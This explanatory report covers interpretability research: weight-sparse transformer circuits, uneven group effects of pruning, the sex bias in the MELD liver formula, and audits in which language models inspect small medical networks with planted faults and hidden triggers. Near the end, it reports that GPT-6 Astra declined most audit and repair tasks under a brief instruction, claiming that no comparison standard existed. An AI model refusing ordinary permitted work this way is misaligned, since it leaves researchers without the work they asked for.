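The gap was widest when the rules used the fewest possibilities. This may be because the right word was more often missing from the top few possibilities for speakers whose pronunciation was rare in the training data, but the study did not test this. The table has no margins of error, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. All four neurosymbolic models used the same concepts and rules, but one had a much wider gap than the ordinary network and another had a much narrower one.

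## Language models with most weights set to zero

Concept models need people to name the concepts before training, which is impractical for a language model that has to handle any topic. Setting most of the weights to exactly zero avoids this step and leaves each unit with only a few connections to trace. This constraint, called weight sparsity, limits the connections inside a model, whereas feature sparsity limits the inputs it uses.

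A language model predicts the next token (a word or short piece of text) from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Neurons work on one token at a time, and attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, almost every weight is non-zero and a neuron can have thousands of connections.

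### Training a sparse model and finding its circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight they would otherwise keep.

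The surviving weights are still too numerous to read all at once, so the researchers looked for the few that matter for a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and pruned the model separately for each one:

1. A program attaches an on-off switch to every node, which is a neuron or one of the other numbers that the layers read and write.
2. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the training data.
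3. The program searches for settings that leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. This corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.
4. The nodes still on, and the non-zero weights between them, form the circuit. Each of these weights is an edge.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotes, but the closing quote must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

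1. Early in the network, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
3. A positive value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

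The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges in the whole network, 9 of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find the circuit by reading the weights, without examples of the task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, whose six main components have 283 edges.

That circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. The averaging causes a problem, because the result depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the circuit predicts two closing brackets when the average is above 0.06:

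| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Two brackets, wrong |

These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Long nested lists are a subgroup of the inputs, so here researchers used a readable circuit to find a subgroup failure before any test had exposed it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that sparsity did not cause the problem.

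The researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The third was only partly readable.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on its training task. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the model depended on them.

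Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as difficult.

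The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training the two together with converters between their internal values. When they changed the "quote type" value in the sparse model and applied the converted change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

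A related design leaves the weights dense but limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active for any token. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons nearly reproduced the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains one prediction, while those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task.

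### Circuits that differ from the full model

A circuit may perform a task differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori examined this using two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but several experiments cast doubt on whether they showed how the models performed the tasks.

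Pruning could produce a small circuit even for a nonsensical task. Drori required the word "is" after a phrase about someone with a male name, and "when" after a phrase about someone with a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word a probability of more than 95%. This task was harder than choosing correctly between "he" and "she", which took about 10 nodes.

Some components also behaved differently once the rest of the model was turned off. One attention head focused on the name in the full model but gave every word equal weight in the circuit. The circuit's answer was right only because the remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names. Another node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

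The experiment most relevant to subgroups used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. In these sentences, the correct pronoun can be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, compared with 89% of mixed-gender ones, so it could not have been following that rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender.

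An auditor who trusted one of these circuits would report a blind spot that the model does not have. A circuit could also handle a group correctly when the full model does not, which would hide a real blind spot. Testing on the original sentences would not reveal either mistake. Success on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes the model's behaviour on other inputs. The bracket circuit has better support, because its structure led to correct predictions of how the full model would fail on inputs unlike those in the task.

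Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. One cause may be that Drori fixed the discarded nodes at zero instead of at their average values. This made the circuits smaller, but Drori later suspected that averages would have represented the model more faithfully, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 more nodes. In a reply below the post, a commenter, apparently from the original team, reports that averages usually gave smaller circuits in the team's own experiments. The commenter also praises the evidence that nodes change their behaviour.

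Another reply offers the explanation that, with so many nodes to choose from, a pruning program can discard a set whose effects cancel out in just the way that gives the right answer. The writer suggests using a second program to find which discarded nodes, when switched back on, make the circuit perform worst. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which discarded nodes can take any value they have on ordinary text. They argue that using average values instead makes little difference.

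### Describing single weights across ordinary text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided narrow tasks by studying one weight at a time on text similar to all of a model's training data. They looked for a short rule that says when the weight matters:

1. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
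2. A separate language model reads these passages and writes 100 candidate rules, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. For each rule, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule holds. The share of the damage that this repairs is the rule's *recovery*.
4. They then restore the weight only where the rule does not hold. The share of the damage repaired this time is the *inverse*.

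The rule's score is the smaller of *recovery* and 1 − *inverse*. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 100 units. Restoring it only where the rule holds reduces the increase to 10, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold reduces the increase to 80, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that always held would pass with a perfect score.

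The strictest test scores each rule on ten new samples of text and counts it as robust only if its average reliably passes. These are the shares of non-zero weights with a passing rule:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
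| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the easier test on one new sample. The stricter test lowers every figure but makes the advantage of sparse models clearer. The rates vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same.

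Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no robust description. Some may need rules the method cannot express, because each rule can refer only to nearby tokens. For one weight in a string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when limited to the current token and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

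A rule describing a weight can score well even if it omits what the weight does on rare inputs. For example, if a weight has 90% of its effect on *import* statements and 10% on some rare construction, a rule that mentions only *import* can pass easily. A weight that matters only for rare inputs may be impossible to score. If removing it raises the loss by 0.5 on only one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.0000005, which is below the smallest effect the researchers could measure reliably.

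### Pruned image models and their errors by group

None of these experiments measured whether sparse training makes a model worse on rare data. The closest evidence comes from studies between 2019 and 2023 of image classifiers. These studies removed weights to make networks smaller and need less computation, not to make them easier to read.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed small weights gradually during training, much as Gao and colleagues later did, and trained 30 networks at each level. They then counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy:

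| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

Chance alone would make about 50 of the 1,000 classes appear affected in this test, so the result for removing 30% of the weights is weak. The results for 70% and 90% are much too large for chance to explain. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. On a simpler ten-class dataset, removing 90% of the weights affected only two classes.

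Some of the predictions that changed were for images with no clear correct label. With 90% of the weights set to zero, the networks' most common prediction changed for about a tenth of the ImageNet test images, and even the unpruned networks were right on only 39.81% of those images. People who examined a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. The classes are also the outcomes the networks predict rather than subgroups of the data.

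Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, did compare groups of people. Their networks decided whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. These are the error rates before pruning and, calculated from the reported percentage increases, after it:

| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
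|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |

The researchers emphasise the second row, where the rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. They link this to blond men making up only 0.85% of the training images. But the errors for men in that row concern men who are not blond, a far larger group. Pruning also raised the share of blond people the model missed, and this increase was larger for women than for men. Blond men had the worst error rate, which was already above 60% before pruning and rose by about five percentage points.

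Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) report the clearest loss of accuracy for a minority group in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. They trained networks to classify faces by ethnicity, then removed weights. As they removed more, accuracy stayed level or rose for white people, who made up 42% of the data, but fell sharply for the group labelled "Others", who made up 7%.

### Why pruning can affect groups differently, and attempted remedies

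Tran and colleagues explain such losses using gradients, which measure how quickly a group's loss changes as the weights change. At the end of training, no small change in the weights can reduce the average loss, so the groups' gradients, each multiplied by the group's share of the data, must sum to zero. If one group makes up 93% of the data and another 7%, the smaller group's gradient must be about 13 times as large, so any small change to the weights affects its loss about 13 times as much.

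A small group is therefore more sensitive to pruning, but pruning doesn't necessarily harm it. If the gradients cancel, a small change that raises one group's loss lowers the other's, so pruning could also benefit the smaller group. Tran and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the harm. A second part of that limit depends partly on how many of a group's cases are close to the boundary between two answers, where a slight change in the network can change the prediction.

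Their remedy adds a penalty during training for differences between groups in these two factors. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, instead limit how much accuracy each group may lose:

group's loss of accuracy − overall loss of accuracy ≤ tolerance

If overall accuracy falls by 3 points and the tolerance is 1 point, no group may lose more than 4. On the face data, after removing 90% of the weights and retraining normally, accuracy for "Others" fell by 10 points more than overall accuracy. The new method greatly reduced such gaps on the training images, but neither it nor the other methods tested solved the problem on new images. All of these remedies need a list of groups, as does training for the worst group.

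### Rare data in weight-sparse language models

The results for image models may not carry over to weight-sparse language models. Pruning an image network reduces its number of non-zero weights, and this loss of capacity may be why it does worse on rare cases. Gao and colleagues can compensate by making the whole model larger, so that a sparse model has as many non-zero weights as a smaller dense one. Another difference is that Tran and colleagues' theory concerns weights removed after training, whereas training continues to adjust the remaining weights in a sparse language model.

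Training could still remove weights that matter only for rare patterns. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a weight that helps only with rare tokens gets fewer updates that make it larger again, so it may fall below the cut-off. Such a weight can still be large, because its size depends partly on how strongly it has to affect a prediction. The model also has a separate, dense table with an entry for every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so rare pairs keep their entries however sparse the rest of the model becomes.

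Gao and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. According to an attendee's notes on a talk by Leo Gao, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the losses had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random starting points. Sparse and dense models therefore have high losses on mostly the same tokens.

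However, a correlation over all tokens can stay high even when the sparse model does much worse on a few of them. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 2, and the sparse model's loss is 2 higher than it should be on a random 1% of tokens. Its probability for the correct token would be about a seventh of what it should be on those tokens, but the correlation would fall only from 0.94 to about 0.935.

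A better test would take a sparse and a dense model with the same average loss and compare them on pieces of code grouped by how often each piece occurs in the training data. No study appears to have done this, although Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work on compressed language models, including a study by Ahia and colleagues of languages and tasks with little data, but those models were dense before compression.

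The 35 models released by Korznikov and colleagues would allow a similar test of limits on how many neurons can be active. Their training method resets any neuron that is active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million, to avoid wasting neurons that do nothing. If the program counts over the roughly 16 million tokens between resets, a neuron must activate about 80 times to avoid being reset. A neuron that had learned a rarer pattern would be reset along with the useless ones.

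## Whether reading the weights reveals a subgroup failure

For about two decades, the formula that ranked Americans waiting for a liver transplant was public and short enough to work out on a pocket calculator, yet it underrated women's risk of dying. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) turns a few blood tests into a score from 6 to 40. Since 2002, it has given priority to the patients most likely to die within three months. The original formula, as printed in *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0*, was

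MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine indicates how well the kidneys work, bilirubin how damaged the liver is, and INR how slowly the blood clots. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

### What the liver formula left out

Creatinine comes from muscle, and the kidneys remove it from the blood. Women usually have less muscle than men, so a woman tends to have less creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well. Suppose a man has a creatinine level of 1.5, a woman with the same kidney function has 1.2, and both have a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.6. The formula gives him 19.7 points and her 17.6, so he ranks higher although they are equally ill.

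Anyone could see that the formula gave creatinine the same weight for everyone and did not include sex. But it contained nothing about muscle, so a reader needed outside medical knowledge to see that leaving out sex mattered. The pneumonia model described earlier was easier to check because its misleading asthma term was visible.

Researchers found the problem in MELD by comparing its scores with other measurements. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), the official briefing on the revised formula, cites a 2007 study by Cholongitas and colleagues, which found that women had lower scores than men with the same kidney filtration rate. In 2018, Allen and colleagues put the difference at 1 to 2.4 points.

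Mathur, Schaubel and colleagues (2011), in *Sex-Based Disparities in Liver Transplant Rates in the United States*, used records of 78,998 candidates to compare what happened to men and women on the waiting list. Bai (2022), in *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants*, cites a study in which women were 14.4% less likely than men to receive a liver and 8.6% more likely to die waiting.

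Such comparisons can reveal a gap without explaining it. *Sex Disparities in Outcome of Patients with Alcohol-Related Liver Cirrhosis* reports that Moylan and colleagues analysed about 45,000 registrations and found that women remained at a disadvantage under MELD. The formula was public, but a Duke Health summary says the disadvantage was "for unknown reasons".

Creatinine was only part of the explanation for women's lower transplant rate. Smaller patients wait longer for a liver that fits, and men more often have a liver cancer that earns extra priority. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports that women in Germany received transplants at 0.89 times the rate of men before MELD and 0.77 times afterwards. Differences in height could explain the gap before MELD.

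### The 2023 revision and its results

On 13 July 2023, the United States switched to a new version:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

A 2016 revision had already added sodium. The new version added sex, the blood protein albumin and two interaction terms, and lowered the creatinine cap from 4 to 3. Its developers fitted it to records of adults who joined the waiting list between 2016 and 2018.

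For a patient with an albumin level of at least 3.5, the 1.33 points have the same effect as raising creatinine by about 13%. In the example above, if sodium and albumin are normal, the gap between the man and the woman shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.2. The correction suits an average woman, so it is too small for some women and too large for others.

Cafarella explains that the underlying problem is low muscle mass, not sex. The committee responsible for the formula rejected muscle mass as an input because no objective measure of it is widely available in hospitals. The committee also considered height, but sex had a larger and more consistent effect. Men with little muscle therefore get no extra points, even though creatinine can understate their risk too.

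Overall, the revision ranked patients correctly 86.9% of the time, barely more than the previous version's 86.2%. But of the 221 women in the test data who died, a net 33 (14.9%) moved into a higher score category, compared with 4.1% of the men who died.

A German study, *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization*, recalculated the MELD scores of 650 women using the creatinine levels that men with similar kidney function would have. This raised the older scores by a median of 2.2 points but MELD 3.0 by only 0.3.

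It is less clear whether fewer women now die waiting. According to Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025), women's transplant rate rose slightly above men's in the first year, but the rate at which patients died or became too ill for surgery did not change significantly. Hep, a liver disease magazine, described an analysis of only newly registered patients, in which the share who died or became too ill within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1% for women and from 9.9% to 7.7% for men. One of the researchers behind that analysis had helped develop MELD 3.0, and more donor livers had also become usable.

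Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* that the revision failed to close the survival gap between men and women. Yet their estimate of the gap in 180-day survival fell from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the data do not establish whether the gap changed.

### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

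Someone who uses a model case by case may also miss a fault that takes no expert knowledge to spot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted inputs. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions.

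The simplest version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight inputs. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same rounded price, so that any difference in people's behaviour would come from how they saw the model.

Neither version included an interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, so both greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

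In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model best predicted its output. But for the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment with prices cut to a tenth gave the same result.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights had no significant effect on these participants, but it again made the others less likely to correct the price.

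Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning's effect fits this explanation. They recommend warning users about unusual cases and asking them for their own estimates first.

The participants were not experts, and they were asked to price apartments, not to look for faults in the model. The weights did help the researchers find a fault, because they could see how much a bathroom added to the predicted price and invent an apartment that the model would misprice. The experiments therefore show that visible weights can hinder people judging single cases, but they are weak evidence about auditors who examine a whole model.

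### The dispute over language models that read weights

An auditor can also ask a language model to read the weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could read a small neural network's raw weights and identify which game the network had learned to play. It could also repair networks by editing their weights, a method they called weight-space programming. For example, it fixed a network that steered a simulated car by changing 3.5% of the network's weights. But when given two copies of a language model with 270 million parameters, it could not tell which one had learned to agree with its user.

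*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed. When other researchers shuffled the weights within each network, the model identified the games no better than chance, so it had not simply been guessing before. But critics objected that the report combined two abilities, because the model read the numbers in small networks without tools but wrote and ran programs for larger ones. Others argued that simple inspection could match the small-network results, or that reading raw weights was little help in predicting the effect of an edit.

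An auditor needs white-box access to the weights if reading them reveals subgroup failures, but black-box access to the model's outputs may be enough if running experiments reveals them. Two studies published that month tested this on small medical networks with planted faults.

### Faults planted in radiotherapy networks

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. A request could go straight to automated planning unless at least one of four rules required a physicist to see it:

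- The lowest dose requested for the tumour area is higher than the highest dose allowed there.
- Too much of the jaw lies inside the tumour area to keep the jaw below its dose limit.
- The dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- The request names a body structure missing from the patient's file.

Each network had eight inputs and two hidden layers, with 433 parameters in the main tests and up to 4,801 in others. The researchers planted faults through the training data. To hide the jaw rule, for example, they made the first rule apply in every training case where the jaw rule applied. A network could then ignore the jaw and still get every training decision right.

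Four pilot networks trained this way missed every request in which only the jaw rule applied, but caught all other kinds of request needing a physicist in the same test set. Repairing this fault corrected about 3.7% of decisions in a wider test, so the failure affected a small subgroup. A test drawn from the training data could not have exposed it.

The main experiment had 21 networks. Twelve ignored one of the rules. Three escalated requests only when the spinal cord limit was more than 3 grays (the unit of radiation dose) too low. Three had a hidden trigger that made them approve requests with a missing structure if the tumour area measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The last three were healthy.

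Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the rules and the weights, but it had no data or tools and could not run code. It had to decide whether each network followed the rules, describe any exceptions and correct them by changing as few weights as possible. The researchers then tested its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted fault | Found from the weights | Found by black-box testing | Found by a simple statistic |
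|---|---|---|---|
| One rule ignored | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Spinal cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The model identified the fault in 16 of the 18 faulty networks. When it received the rules without the weights, it picked the jaw rule as the most likely fault in all three attempts, but predicted that the network would escalate too many requests instead of too few. Its correct answers therefore depended on the weights.

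But finding the first two kinds of fault did not take a language model. When a network ignores a rule, the weights on that rule's inputs tend to be small, so the researchers could find the ignored rule by comparing average weight sizes. For the shifted threshold, they looked at single units that compare the cord limit with the lowest dose the anatomy allows. With the networks' scaling, such a unit switches on when the limit is too low by

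−10 × bias ÷ weight

grays. A unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −0.5 would switch on at 2.5 grays. In the faulty networks, the earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 grays, compared with at most 0.03 in the others that had one. The researchers chose both statistics knowing which faults they had planted. The language model had to choose its own checks.

### Healthy networks, missed faults and risky repairs

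Claude Opus 5.5 was much less reliable at recognising a network with no fault. It examined five healthy networks, including two from the pilot. It cleared two without being forced to answer. It ran out of time on two others, and when the researchers required a verdict, it tentatively cleared one and reported a nonexistent fault in the other. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

The repair proposed with the false alarm changed two parameters and made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. A hospital that accepted it without testing would have made a working network worse. Safety filters interrupted most of the audits of healthy networks, so these results may understate what the model could do.

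All four networks in the pilot also had a fault that nobody had planted. They approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. The model reported the jaw fault in each network but did not mention this one, so an audit that finds one fault may still have missed others.

When the model identified a fault correctly, its repair always worked. The repairs changed a median of three parameters, and 14 of the 16 introduced no new errors. Retraining on 200,000 correctly labelled requests also repaired every network, including those with triggers, but it changed nearly every parameter, which is much harder for a physicist to check than a change to three.

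Some repairs used very large weights, though, and failed when the researchers ran the network in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use for speed. The score became undefined, and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

The researchers could also write the four rules as a program and compare its answers with those of each network. This comparison took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks and separated every faulty network from every healthy one. It requires an exact rule for the right answer, which is rarely available when a model predicts something like death or default.

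### A network that underrated deaths among women farmers

Liu and Yang studied networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They compared how well GPT-6 Astra performed with the weights but no tools, with a calculator that could run code on the weights, and with a calculator that could only get the network's predictions.

In one task, the model had to describe what a network had learned. The networks' inputs included laboratory values with meaningless names, so medical knowledge could not help. Some networks contained a planted threshold, above which one value raised the risk, and others an interaction between two values. These are the numbers of runs in which the model recovered the planted relationship, using a one-sentence instruction for the runs without tools:

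| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, the model could not do enough arithmetic for the larger networks. It sometimes worked out how the network behaved near an average patient and generalized that pattern to all patients. With a calculator, neither the size of the network nor seeing the weights made a difference.

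The second task was to find a biased subgroup. Liu and Yang altered the training labels for women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. The resulting network put this group's log-odds of death 1.6 lower than a network trained on correct labels did, which divides the odds by about five. A patient in the group with a 50% risk would appear to have a 17% risk.

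The model had to list groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics. Liu and Yang counted the group as found if at least half of all the people in the reported or true group were in both, and the model got the direction and rough size of the error right. They also gave the model the unbiased network to test for false alarms.

| Auditor and access | Biased group found | False alarms on the unbiased network |
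|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, weights, no tools | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, calculator and weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, calculator and predictions only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Program that searches combinations of conditions | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Program that fits a small decision tree | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

With the calculator, the model reported groups that matched the true one almost exactly. Without tools, it set the age limit at 70 instead of 65 in both successful runs. The search program made the same mistake. It took less than a second, but its designers had the advantage of knowing what kind of group to look for. Three other OpenAI models used a calculator and the weights. Two of them found the group, also with an age limit of 70, and two raised false alarms.

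The model produced these results with a detailed instruction to choose a reasonable standard of comparison and continue. With only the one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often with the explanation that nobody could identify a distortion without such a standard. Supplying a standard in the prompt did not solve the problem, since every run without tools that used that standard on the unbiased network raised a false alarm.

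Repair was the only task that required the weights, and the model did worse on it than on the other tasks. In one test, Liu and Yang asked it to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. The outputs of their networks change smoothly with age, so none could make an exact jump at 65. In all three runs without a stated tolerance, the model added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which minimised the largest error but left the bias between the groups unchanged.

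With a calculator and a tolerance, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 and changed other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average. A short program did slightly better and took 0.2 seconds.

### Why the studies appear to disagree about black-box testing

In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, black-box testing found all five of the ignored rules and shifted thresholds it was given, correctly classified the one healthy network, and found one of the three triggers, the same number as reading the weights. These detection results do not support Liu and Yang's statement that black-box testing did worse than reading the weights. Testing took two to three minutes per network, while reading took up to tens of minutes.

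Black-box testing was less precise than reading the weights, however. Claude Opus 5.5 could send each network at most 150 requests and had no calculator. Only 5 of its 11 claims from black-box testing were fully correct, compared with 32 of 38 claims from reading weights, although the second figure includes other language models and other networks. GPT-6 Astra had a calculator that could compute thousands of predictions at once, and it placed the boundaries of the biased group almost perfectly without seeing the weights. The studies therefore show that black-box testing can find subgroup failures. GPT-6 Astra was probably more precise than Claude Opus 5.5 in these tests because it could run more of them and had a calculator.

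Both methods can miss the triggers. An auditor who sends 150 varied requests may send very few that fall in a window 4 cubic centimetres wide. Liu and Yang's biased group, which made up 4% of patients, was much easier to sample. Reading the weights doesn't guarantee finding triggers either. Nusrat and Nusrat cite proofs that someone can build triggers that no efficient inspection of a network would reveal.

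### What the audits leave open about readable models

Both studies tested access to the weights of small, ordinary neural networks, and neither tested a readable structure. A person can read a rule from a line of a points score, but not from one of the 433 parameters in a radiotherapy network. In a rule list, the hidden trigger would appear as a condition on the size of the tumour area, and an auditor would see it without testing a request in that range. The finding that access to the weights added nothing measurable therefore does not show that readable weights are useless.

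The audits also tested for a different kind of failure than readability constraints tend to cause. The network that underrated women farmers had learned a pattern specific to them. GPT-6 Astra found this pattern by fitting an additive model to the network's predictions and looking for people for whom the two models' predictions differed.

The same method would not detect the failure of the additive model described earlier, which missed a reversed effect in 5% of cases, because another additive model would reproduce its predictions exactly. The method could also flag a real difference as a distortion, since it compares predictions with each other and not with patient outcomes.

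Claude Opus 5.5 found rules that networks had left out, but it had a written protocol that listed those rules. The liver formula came with no such list, so its readers had to learn from physiology or patient records that the same creatinine level could mean different things in men and women.

Earlier studies come closer to testing language models on readable structures. According to Liu and Yang, researchers had language models read the curves of additive models and flag effects that contradicted existing knowledge, but did not test whether those effects were real. A language model used this way might flag a curve showing asthma as protective for pneumonia patients, but to find the fault in MELD, it would have to identify a missing input.

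## How subgroup failures are tested for before use

Auditors can see how a model treats a group by reading it, but they need to compare its predictions with real outcomes to learn how often it is wrong about that group. They do this on test data, which is kept out of training. The simplest method is to calculate the error rate for each group that someone has thought to name.

### Error rates for named groups

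Suppose a model errs on 10% of people overall but on 6 of the 31 women over 80 (19%) in the test data. The 95% confidence interval for the women's error rate, a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of such tests, runs from about 9% to 36%. Because this range includes 10%, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is really worse for these women. If their true error rate were 10%, a sample of 31 would still contain six or more errors about 8% of the time.

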